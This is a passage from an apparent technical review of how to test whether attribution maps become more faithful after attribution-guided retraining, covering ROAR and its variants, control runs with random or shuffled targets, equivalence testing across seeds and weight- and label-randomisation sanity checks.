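1. Train a network on the original pictures and use its attribution maps to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour in both sets, at levels from 10% to 90%.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random weights, on the masked training images.
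4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the masked test images. Lower accuracy is better, because it means the removed pixels held information that the new network could not find elsewhere.

The training in step 3 produces an evaluation network. This training is part of the measurement and is separate from attribution-guided retraining. To compare $f_0$ with $f_1$, a researcher would run the last three steps once with each model's maps, training the evaluation networks in the same way both times. Neither $f_0$ nor $f_1$ classifies a masked picture, so their masking robustness and overconfidence cannot affect the result.

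Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which removed the uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

ROAR's weakness is that its evaluation network can learn from evidence the original network ignored. Suppose the meadow classifier relies only on the grass and its map correctly marks the grass. When ROAR removes the grass from every picture, the evaluation network learns to recognise the cow instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score. If attribution-guided retraining then spreads the map over the grass and the cow while the classifier still relies only on the grass, the ROAR score improves even though the map has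 become less faithful.

Redundant evidence can keep accuracy high until all of it is removed, which is one reason Hooker and colleagues tested several levels of removal. A sudden fall in accuracy at some level can reveal the redundancy, but it does not show how much of that evidence the original network used.

With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed, two common methods did worse than a random ranking. Accuracy was 66.75% for the input gradient and 68.20% for integrated gradients, compared with 63.53% for the random ranking (lower is better). Averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the image did far better, at 11.09%, as did VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, at 10.41%.

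### The shape of the removed area

Part of that lead may come from the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from each image in a set of bird photographs, without using any network to choose them. Accuracy after retraining was 70.99% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.15% when they removed a single rectangle. Scattered gaps leave the outline of a bird visible, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

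Blurring real attribution maps before running ROAR improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce distortions in removal tests.

In a small example from the proof, each picture has two pixels, and the label depends only on the first. If a map always ranks the first pixel higher, whatever the network does, removing the higher-ranked pixel always removes all information about the label. The map gets the best possible ROAR score even though it contains no information about the network.

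This matters for attribution-guided retraining because many explanation losses make maps smoother. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's total variation (how much neighbouring pixels differ) alongside its ROAR score. A researcher could also blur the maps of $f_0$ until they are as smooth as those of $f_1$ and check whether $f_1$ still scores better.

### Negative scores that give away the answer

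*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason why common methods scored worse than random. Many methods give negative scores to parts of the input that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts first, so the most negative parts remain longest, and the retrained model can use them to predict the label.

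Suppose a curve appears in 80 pictures of class A and 20 pictures of class B. At first, a picture with the curve has an 80% chance of belonging to A. The curve gets a positive score in A and a negative score in B, so ROAR deletes it from A and leaves it in B. Now every picture that still has the curve belongs to B. The evaluation network learns this, and accuracy stays high even though the map scored the curve correctly. Cai and colleagues found a similar effect in handwritten digits, where the pixels with negative scores left over from a 7 formed a 1.

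Even pixels on the object itself can get negative scores. Suppose A and B are the only classes and start with equal raw scores. If a pixel raises A's raw score by 1 and B's by 2, the probability of A falls from 50% to 27%. A map of the probability then gives the pixel a negative score, although the pixel raises A's raw score.

One remedy is to remove features by the magnitude of their scores, so that strong evidence goes first whichever class it supports. Redundant features with low scores can still survive. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the highest-ranked features, blank the rest and train a new network on what remains. In this test, called keep-and-retrain, higher accuracy is better. These are their results with 90% of the pixels blanked:

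| Data | Test | Random | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ROAR (lower is better) | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST | keep-and-retrain (higher is better) | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | keep-and-retrain | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL-10 | ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
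| STL-10 | keep-and-retrain | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

All three methods are worse than random under ROAR and better than random under keep-and-retrain, though the input gradient is only barely better on STL-10. For both the input gradient and SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10, the lowest-ranked tenth of pixels was slightly more informative than the highest-ranked tenth.

Keep-and-retrain ranks integrated gradients first, as theory predicts, and Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the test is valid. This is weak support, because the test fills removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses. Integrated gradients also multiplies by each pixel's difference from that baseline, so a pixel that already matches it scores zero. If the baseline is black, the top-ranked pixels in MNIST must lie on the digit, and a new network can classify the digit from them regardless of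 what the original network used.

Keep-and-retrain no longer penalises a faithful map for redundancy in the data, but it has a more basic limit: it cannot detect an unfaithful map that marks other useful evidence. In the meadow picture, a new network can learn to recognise meadows with cows from either the grass or the cow alone, so the faithful map that marks the grass does well, but so does an unfaithful map that marks the cow.

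Hooker and colleagues had tried keeping pixels and concluded that it separated methods poorly. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison was unfair, because the two winning methods under ROAR produce only positive scores and so avoid the sign problem. This is partly right. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods, those methods did slightly better than random, but VarGrad kept its large lead.

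Mask shape is a likely reason for the rest, since VarGrad tended to remove whole objects. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the top 10% of ImageNet pixels, accuracy was 53.38% for VarGrad, 63.60% for random pixels and 70.38% for integrated gradients. A compact patch shows less of a picture than scattered pixels do. Keeping pixels may therefore lower the scores of the same smooth maps that score well under ROAR.

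### Fine-tuning only the final layer

Training new networks also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. Cai and colleagues reduce the computation by starting from the network under study, freezing all but its final layer and fine-tuning that layer on masked images. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, this was 100 times faster than keep-and-retrain.

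Freezing also keeps the test closer to the original network, since the final layer can only use patterns that the earlier layers already detect. Cai and colleagues measured accuracy once with the highest-ranked pixels kept and once with pixels removed by magnitude, at nine levels. They summarised each attribution method by the area between the two accuracy curves. The area is roughly the average gap in percentage points, and a larger gap is better:

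| Attribution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 26.01 | −1.44 | −0.41 | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.48 | 5.24 | 0.92 | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | – | – | – | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.48 | 20.03 | 21.67 | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | – | – | – | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | – | – | – | 30.07 | 30.05 |

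Expected gradients average over many baselines, and the smoothed version of integrated gradients adds noise along the path from the baseline. Integrated gradients did well on four networks but almost failed on Swin-T, a Transformer for images. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions may cancel along the straight path from the baseline, and they also suspect that the gradient stays flat along much of it. For $f=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at the point $(1,1)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$, both attributions are zero, although changing either input alone would change the output.

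Given this result, a change in one attribution method's score from before to after retraining may not carry over to other methods, because retraining could make the network easier or harder for that particular method to explain.

Fine-tuning the final layer also does not change how the earlier layers respond to blanks, so any robustness to masking that $f_1$ gained in those layers still affects the result. Each network therefore needs its own random-order baseline.

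### DiffROAR: comparing two ways of training

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used a variant of ROAR to compare networks instead of attribution methods. They ranked pixels by the size of the input gradient, which avoids the sign problem. They then made one dataset showing only the top $k$% of pixels and another showing only the bottom $k$%, and trained a new network on each:

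$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy with the top }k\%-\text{accuracy with the bottom }k\% .$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the lowest-ranked pixels contain more information about the label than the highest-ranked ones.

Shah and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones of the same design. This is close to a before-and-after test, although they trained the two kinds separately. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad classes from ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative when $k$ was below 40%. The adversarially trained networks scored well above them, and training against larger perturbations increased the scores further. On images of house numbers, the adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher when the test used the top and bottom 10% of pixels.

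Subtracting the bottom score removes some of the bias from mask shape. A blurred random map is as likely to put a useful region at the bottom as at the top, so smoothness doesn't raise its score on average. But a map that always ranks the centre first would still score well on photographs with centred subjects, whatever pixels the network used. DiffROAR shows that the top-ranked pixels of adversarially trained networks hold more information about the label, but not that those networks rely on them.

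Shah and colleagues therefore added a test in which they knew which part of each image was informative. Each image contained a digit and an uninformative pattern, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction. The gradients of ordinary networks still highlighted both parts, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The better maps were also more faithful, at least in this dataset.

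### Adapting the network with random masks

ROAR and its variants use the attribution map to select which parts of the image to blank. The blank area may then outline an object, and the evaluation network can learn to recognise that outline. Random masks avoid this because their shape contains no information about the class.

For the single-patch test described earlier, Hesse and colleagues first fine-tune each network with one random patch missing from half of the training images. The other half stay intact to keep complete images within the training distribution. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 this way took about seven hours. Its accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92% on complete images and from 41.94% to 53.97% on images with the most damaging patch removed.

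They also checked that fine-tuning had not produced a very different network. The original and adapted ResNet-50 differed by 0.049 on average in their confidence in the correct class, compared with 0.133 for the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. For the same pairs, the differences between Grad-CAM maps were 0.047 and 0.193. These checks are reassuring but indirect, since two networks can give similar answers for different reasons.

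Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, extend the approach to larger groups of features. They fine-tune a network once on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of their features removed at random. To test a map that marks $s$ of the $n$ features, they remove a random part of the marked set instead of all of it. The share removed is

$$\alpha^{+}=\min\big(\alpha,\ \beta n/s\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share they would otherwise remove. With 200 patches, 50 of them marked, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, they would remove 20 marked patches instead of 25, because the network never saw more than 20 missing in training. The fall in accuracy should be large for marked patches and small in a matching test on unmarked ones.

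To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took a good attribution method and degraded it with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew the versions' correct order. F-Fidelity recovered that order better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text. But because F-Fidelity limits how much is removed, the marked patches left in the picture may be enough for the prediction, in which case accuracy will not fall even when the network relies on all the marked patches.

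### Faithfulness as agreement and validity

Some researchers adapt models to missing features during ordinary training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models (2023)* describes fine-tuning RoBERTa, a text model, on texts with masked words, so that masked text is no longer an unusual input. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this idea into a definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a set of interventions, such as masking words, and a tolerance $\xi$. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

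- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention on the output to within $\xi$, so that $|\Delta\ell-\widehat{\Delta\ell}|\le\xi$. Here $\Delta\ell$ is the measured change in the raw score and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change that the attribution predicts.
- Validity: the network's training included such interventions or prepared it for them explicitly.

The language model Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked words, so masking a word is a valid way to remove it from the input. Covering part of an image with a black square is not valid for most image classifiers, because they weren't trained on images with missing parts.

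It is sensible to require validity before trusting a measurement, but the requirement unfairly favors masked training in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose $f_1$ was trained on inputs with blanked features and $f_0$ was not. Under this definition, a map of $f_1$ can count as faithful to the effects of blanking, but a map of $f_0$ cannot, however well it predicts them. Retraining would then appear to improve faithfulness even if the new map predicted those effects no better than the old one.

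Agreement can also favour a network that is robust to masking. The cow classifier described earlier recognises a cow from any single region and loses only 0.05 of its confidence when one region is masked. If we measure confidence instead of the raw score and set the tolerance at 0.05, an attribution map of all zeros meets the condition. A fair comparison would express the error relative to the size of the effects, or compare the rankings.

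Madsen and colleagues define a word's attribution as the change in the raw score from masking that word. When the interventions mask single words, the attributions therefore match the score changes exactly for any network, whether or not it was trained on masked inputs. Agreement is a real test only when the interventions go beyond single words, for example by masking several together.

### Which test to use before and after retraining

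The best option is to copy each network and fine-tune both copies in the same way on random masks, with the same fill and number of steps. Both copies then meet the validity condition, and $f_1$ loses most of the advantage it gained from seeing blanks earlier. The researcher can then apply the single-patch test by Hesse and colleagues, using the difference between two raw scores as the output.

This test is better suited here than ROAR, DiffROAR or keep-and-retrain because it measures how a network close to the one under study responds. It removes every patch in turn, whatever the map marks, so $f_1$ cannot benefit from having learned to recognise masks made from its own maps. Rank correlation is unaffected by overconfidence, and a random ranking scores zero on average for every network. If the fine-tuning masks were large enough, F-Fidelity can then test groups of patches, which matters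 when evidence is redundant.

Fine-tuning could undo part of what attribution-guided retraining achieved, so the researcher should compare each fine-tuned copy with its original on unmasked images and score the attribution maps of both. If the two copies still differ widely in accuracy on randomly masked images, $f_0$ may need more fine-tuning on such images.

The single-patch test also measures how removing each patch affects each copy, which directly shows how much the copy relies on that patch. If the effects are nearly equal in both copies, only the maps have changed, as when the removal curves match. If the effects have grown for the patches marked by the training targets and shrunk elsewhere, the network itself has changed in the way the stronger claim requires.

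## Control runs with random, irrelevant or shuffled targets

Fine-tuning copies of the old and new networks on random masks can show that retraining changed what a network relies on, but not which part of the retraining caused the change. Finding the cause requires a control run, which repeats the retraining with one part changed. If the attribution maps caused a gain, the gain should shrink when useless maps replace them.

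The six control runs below test different rival explanations:

| Control run | What it keeps | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fine-tuning with no attribution loss | data, number of steps, learning rate | extra training is enough |
| Random masks of the same size | the loss, the share hidden, the fill | practice with missing parts is enough |
| Inverted targets | the loss and its strength | any pressure on the maps helps, whatever they mark |
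| Maps shuffled between images | realistic shapes and positions | the network only learns where evidence usually lies |
| Maps from an untrained network | dependence on the picture | edges and contrast are enough, and nothing learned is needed |
| A plain regulariser of similar strength | the fall in training accuracy | the loss only reduces overfitting |

Equal fine-tuning is the most common of these controls. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, for example, models trained only on the correct labels often gained less than 0.01 in faithfulness or became less faithful. Extra training therefore doesn't explain the larger gains in models trained on explanations. But other explanations might have worked just as well, and only controls with altered targets can test that.

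### Random and inverted targets in visual question answering

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, compared human targets with random targets, inverted targets and a plain regulariser. In visual question answering (VQA), a network answers a question about a picture. Networks often guess the answer from the question alone. The dataset VQA-CPv2 penalises such guessing because the common answers differ between its training and test questions. For yes/no questions, the more common answer changes from "no" in training to "yes" in the test.

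Two methods had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 percentage points, apparently by making networks look at the right part of the picture. HINT trains the network's gradients to rank image regions in the same order as people do. SCR penalises the network when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the same trained network, UpDn, with four kinds of importance scores:

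- the human scores, from 0 to 1
- inverted scores, equal to 1 minus the human score
- random scores that stayed fixed throughout training
- random scores that changed with every pass through the data.

They also tried a penalty that uses no importance scores. Alongside the usual loss, it trains the network to give every possible answer, right or wrong, a score of zero. The figures in the table are averages over five runs, with accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the rank correlation between the network's gradients and the human scores.

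| Fine-tuning | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy on VQAv2 | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 0.011 |
| HINT, human scores | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 | 0.102 |
| HINT, inverted scores | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 | −0.005 |
| HINT, fixed random scores | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 | 0.051 |
| HINT, changing random scores | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 | 0.057 |
| Zero-score penalty on 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 | −0.105 |

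HINT gained about 8 points whether the scores were human, inverted or random. SCR's test accuracy also barely varied, staying between 49.1% and 49.2% in all four versions. The penalty without any scores did about as well, although it pushed the network's gradients further from the human scores.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the fall in training accuracy. Every version of the fine-tuning made the network fit its training data less closely, which weakened its tendency to give the usual answer. This helps on VQA-CPv2, where the usual answers differ between training and test, but every version lost accuracy on VQAv2, where they stay the same. The results by question type support this account. With human scores, HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on number questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects.

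They also measured how often two networks were both right or both wrong on the same question. By this measure, HINT with human scores agreed with the inverted and random versions on 90% to 92% of questions, and with the original network on 84%. Their conclusion that the versions don't work in fundamentally different ways is mostly right, but the two random versions agreed with each other on 96.9% of questions. The human scores therefore seem to have changed which questions the network got right, though not how many.

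For SCR, human and random scores gave equal totals, but the results differed more by question type. On yes/no questions, human scores gave 70.3% and random scores 74.7%. On questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, human scores gave 48.0%, slightly above the original network's 47.2%, while random scores gave 45.1%. Human scores may therefore have helped on questions where merely changing how the network guesses could not, so a control run should report results by category as well as overall.

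Human scores also produced the best grounding, meaning that the network's most influential region was more often one that people considered relevant. Even so, this region was among the three most relevant for only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's. The correlations in the table show that random scores produced about half of HINT's improvement in agreement with people, so even a rise in localisation cannot be attributed to the targets without a control run. With SCR, inverted scores led to a higher correlation (0.058) than human scores did (0.034).

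### The reply about noisy targets

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the usual experiments underrate human targets. UpDn receives only a list of objects from an object detector, not the picture. If the detector misses a cow, no target can teach the network to use it. In GQA, a dataset with detailed annotations of each scene, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant objects correctly identified, as did 26% of the questions in the test set with changed answer frequencies.

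The targets were also inaccurate, because the usual procedure marks any detected object that overlaps the right area. This marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 when the object's identity had to match too. Reich and Schultz therefore added the missing objects to the training inputs, marked only objects with the right identity, and tested on questions whose relevant objects were all present. They applied this to HINT, SCR and a method by Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, that combines several losses based on human targets. The table shows each method's gain over a network with the same inputs but no explanation loss, in percentage points, on test questions with changed answer frequencies:

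| Method | Usual inputs, overlap targets | Corrected inputs, overlap targets | Corrected inputs, identity targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.09 | +0.89 | +1.63 |
| SCR | +0.21 | +1.38 | +1.80 |
| VisFIS | +1.68 | +3.86 | +6.30 |

The last two columns differ only in the targets, so they serve as a mild control. More accurate targets helped all three methods, which suggests that the content of a target can matter. The evidence is good for VisFIS but weak for HINT and SCR, because their differences are only 0.74 and 0.42 points and the GQA results include no measure of variation between training runs. When the network was LXMERT, which is larger, SCR gave the same accuracy with both kinds of target, and HINT did worse than training without an explanation loss.

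Noisy targets could explain why human scores did no better than random ones on VQA-CPv2, but not why random scores, inverted scores and a penalty with no scores all produced the same 8-point gain. Reich and Schultz also tried their corrections on VQA-HAT, a collection of human attention maps from the same source as HINT's targets, and found no consistent benefit. They suggest this may be because the annotations are sparse and the questions less explicit. They didn't test random or inverted targets. Doing so on the corrected GQA data would show how much of the 1.63 or 6.30 points depends on marking the right objects.

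### Random targets that do harm

Ying and colleagues tested VisFIS with random targets, and the accuracy gain disappeared. VisFIS trains the network to answer from the important objects alone, to give uncertain predictions without them, to ignore unimportant objects, and to match its gradients to the human scores. On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes whose relevant objects are known exactly, VisFIS raised accuracy on questions with changed answer frequencies from 36.80% to 43.78%. With random targets, accuracy fell to 33.28%. Two other datasets showed the same pattern.

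However, a random control can exaggerate the value of real targets if the random ones do harm. In this control, the same random objects counted as important for a given question throughout training, so the network had to keep learning the answer from objects that might have nothing to do with it. Ying and colleagues also trained a network on random subsets of objects that changed every time, which gave it practice at answering with objects missing, and it reached 39.08%. VisFIS is 10.5 points ahead of the harmful control with fixed objects but only 4.7 points ahead of the one with changing subsets. Ying and colleagues rightly report the smaller figure as its gain over the best training without human targets.

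They then randomised the targets for one loss at a time. Accuracy fell to 36.70% when they randomised the important objects used for answering, and to 39.58% when they randomised the scores for matching gradients. With random targets in the loss on unimportant objects, accuracy was 44.20%, slightly higher than with the full method, so that loss apparently doesn't need human information. They could not have found this by randomising everything at once.

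### Shuffled maps and targets from the picture alone

Random targets also differ from real maps, which tend to form patches in typical places. Shuffling the real maps between images keeps their shapes and positions but pairs each map with the wrong image. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) used this control when fine-tuning the attention weights of ViT-B/16, an image Transformer, on maps of where people looked. The network trained on correctly paired maps matched human gaze better than the one trained on shuffled maps on all five measures of attention.

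Training on shuffled maps sometimes produced a sizeable share of the gain from training on the right ones, although Knights describes the change in the control as marginal. The original network gave animate objects 0.021 more attention than inanimate ones. This difference rose to 0.025 after training on shuffled maps and 0.029 after training on the right ones, so shuffled maps produced about half the increase that the right maps did. They also produced over a quarter of the drop in entropy, a measure of how widely attention spreads over the picture. One likely reason is that people tend to look near the centre, so a map from the wrong photograph is still partly right.

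Some control targets depend on the image but contain no human or learned knowledge about it. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) includes a control whose target is the brightness of each pixel. Training with this target performed better than training without an explanation loss. Maps from an untrained network would be a similar control, since they can follow edges in the image without reflecting anything learned. For text, *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) compares language models fine-tuned on real explanations with models fine-tuned on random words instead. Most kinds of random words gave better results than no explanation, although real explanations did best. Outperforming a run with no explanation loss is therefore a weak test.

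### The missing run for saliency guided training

The same design applies when the targets come from the network itself, as in saliency guided training, which hides the features with the lowest gradients. Ismail and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and, at test time, with a random ranking of words or pixels, but not with training on random masks. Their gains could therefore come from hiding features during training, regardless of which features are hidden.

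For images, a random-mask run would keep the starting weights, the order of the training images, the number of steps, the KL term, the 50% share of hidden pixels and the random colour values. Only the choice of hidden pixels would change, with a new random half at every step. Random masks hide more of the evidence than low-gradient masks do, so the KL term will usually be larger and the same $\lambda$ will have a stronger effect on training. Researchers could run both methods at several values of $\lambda$ and compare networks with equal accuracy.

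To show that the gradient maps help, saliency guided training would have to beat a random removal order by more than the random-mask run does. A better raw score would not be enough. In the MNIST removal test, for example, a network trained on random masks may lose accuracy slowly whichever pixels are removed. Its area under the accuracy curve would then be larger, and so worse, even if its map ranked the pixels just as well. For text, comprehensiveness is the most useful score because the loss doesn't directly reward it.

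If saliency guided training and training with random masks had the same gain over a random order, the gradient maps would have added nothing beyond what random masks provide. If saliency guided training had the larger gain, two further runs would help narrow down the reason: one that hides the highest-ranked features instead of the lowest, and one that shuffles the masks so that each image gets another image's mask. If saliency guided training also did better than the run with shuffled masks, that would show that the map has to fit the particular image.

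The nearest published comparison is in the appendix to *VisFIS*, which reports both kinds of training for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI. The scores are in percentage points, and the maps come from showing the network one object at a time:

| Training | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.66 | 47.56 |
| Saliency guided | −7.13 | 21.23 |
| Random masks | −5.29 | 22.48 |

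Random masks reproduced about 96% of the improvement in sufficiency from saliency guided training. Comprehensiveness got much worse with both methods, though slightly less so with random masks. Robustness to masking would produce this pattern, just as it raises both insertion and deletion scores. The control is imperfect because the random-mask network trained on the correct answers to masked inputs, while saliency guided training matches the outputs for masked and full inputs. The comparison also uses detected objects instead of pixels and includes no random-order scores. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that the gradient maps caused much of the change in this network.

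No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the full comparison with faithfulness as the outcome. *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to saliency guided training that makes a network's internal features less correlated. It reports an area of 3,707.19 on MNIST, against 4,458.52 for saliency guided training and 5,353.33 for ordinary training. Its ablations test decorrelation without saliency guidance and vary the share of hidden pixels, but none hides random pixels, and all measure only accuracy.

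Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, compared low-saliency, high-saliency and random masks of equal size, though again only for accuracy. They took maps from an already trained ResNet-18, blacked out one square in each extra copy of a training image, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the originals and copies. With four copies per image and squares covering 20% of the area, the results were:

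| Square | CIFAR-100 photographs | Malware files shown as images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.65% | 72.83% |
| Random | 59.47% | 70.62% |
| Low saliency | 63.05% | 71.08% |
| High saliency | 54.07% | 69.68% |

On photographs, the maps clearly identified areas that the new network did not need. On malware images, the difference between masking low-saliency squares and masking random ones changed sign between seeds in six of the eight settings. The advantage of low-saliency masks thus depends on the kind of data, so a random-mask result from photographs can't replace one from another field.

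### How to compare the runs

Two training runs with the same settings give different networks, because the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Each control therefore needs several runs with different seeds. Testing one pair of networks on thousands of images measures the difference between them precisely, but doesn't show whether another pair would differ in the same way. The very small p-values in Knights have this limit, because they come from tests that compare thousands of images. Ying and colleagues accounted for variation across both seeds and test questions by repeatedly drawing random samples of each.

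Even many seeds may not be enough to show whether guidance helps. Ferreira and colleagues trained 15 networks for each setting, and the attention-guided networks scored 2.1 points higher on average on full-length film reviews. But the standard deviation between seeds was 2.44 for guided training and 4.38 for ordinary training. These figures give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 4.8 points for the difference, which is compatible with anything from no gain to a large one.

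Pairing makes a comparison more precise. Some images are easy for every network, and subtracting two scores for the same image removes this shared variation. If the scores of networks A and B have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ across images and a correlation of $\rho$, their difference has the variance

$$\sigma_D^2=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B .$$

If two networks' scores on the same images each have a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.09. With different images for each network, it would be 0.28, and the researcher would need ten times as many images for the same precision. Runs can also share a seed, as they did when Ebrahimi and colleagues subtracted the random-mask result from the guided one within each seed. It is sensible to average the paired differences over images first,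 then use the variation between seeds to calculate the confidence interval.

The networks should also have about the same accuracy. A control that makes the classifier less accurate will change its insertion and deletion scores for reasons unrelated to its maps. In the VisFIS experiments, random targets reduced accuracy even on questions like those in training, from 72.82% to 69.70%. Researchers can stop the runs at equal accuracy, or score only images that both networks classify correctly, provided they put the same effort into tuning every run. Otherwise the control may score worse only because nobody tuned it. Choosing the criterion for selecting settings is a separate problem, which is easier to examine on data with known evidence.

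Often the important result is that two runs do equally well, which an ordinary significance test can't establish. A high p-value may mean that the runs are equal or that there were too few seeds to detect a difference. To show equivalence, the researcher decides in advance on a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The runs count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the margin.

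Suppose retraining raises the insertion gain over a random order by 0.12, and the researcher decides that a difference of less than 0.03 between real and random targets would not matter. Three pairs of runs give differences of 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03. The interval is −0.036 to 0.049, which extends beyond the margin, so the result is inconclusive. Two more pairs give 0.00 and 0.02, which narrows the interval to −0.010 to 0.026. It now lies within the margin, so the runs count as equivalent. An ordinary test would have found no significant difference with three pairs or with five.

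Shrestha and colleagues relied on such a test. They drew 5,000 groups of test questions, averaged each group's accuracy over the five runs, and found p-values of at least 0.3 between the versions of each method. Averaging over the runs hides the variation between them, and the p-values alone would not show that human and random scores are equivalent. It is more convincing that versions of the same method differed by at most 0.2 points, compared with a gain of 8 or 9. They would probably count as equivalent within a margin of one point, but confirming this would require the results of the individual runs.

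A Bayes factor is another way to find positive evidence for equality. It compares how probable the data are if two networks are equally good with how probable they are if the networks differ. Knights reports a factor of 222 in favour of equal accuracy on ImageNet before and after fine-tuning. The factor depends on the size of the difference assumed under the alternative hypothesis, because data that show almost no difference are stronger evidence against a large difference than against a small one. Choosing an equivalence margin involves a similar judgement, but readers can more easily disagree with the margin because it is in the units of the score.

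## Randomising the weights and the labels

Control runs change the targets of the explanation loss. Two older tests instead change what the network has learned, by giving it random weights or training it on random labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced both tests to judge attribution methods. If an attribution map looks much the same afterwards, it probably depended little on what the network had learned. With some changes, the tests can also help show why maps look tidy after retraining.

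### The two tests

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. They recomputed the map after each step. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

In the label test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. They then trained a network until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. It could only do this by memorising the labels, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

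They used four measures of similarity between two maps:

- the rank correlation of the signed attributions
- the rank correlation of their absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
- the correlation between the maps' HOGs (histograms of oriented gradients), which summarise the direction of edges in each patch.

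Low similarity counts as a pass. The networks were Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing. These were the main results:

| Attribution method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | signs change almost at once, but the object's outline remains | signs change, but the outline remains |
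| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but the map still marks most of the digit |

Guided backpropagation passes the gradient back through the network but sets negative values to zero along the way. It became popular because its maps look cleaner than ordinary gradient maps.

### Maps that show the picture instead of the network

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an image-processing method that marks sharp changes in brightness. Its output closely resembled some attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation, even though it uses no network. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the classifier recognised the bird, although the same outline would appear for any classifier.

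A network with random weights can still have a gradient that marks the edges in an image. For example, suppose a row of eight pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2. A one-layer network computes a total at each pixel, using the random weights 1, −2.5 and 1 for the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour. It sets negative totals to zero and adds up the rest. Only the fourth pixel, just before the step in brightness, gives a positive total (1 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5). The gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels is therefore 0, 0, 1, −2.5, 1, 0, 0, 0, which is nonzero only around the edge.

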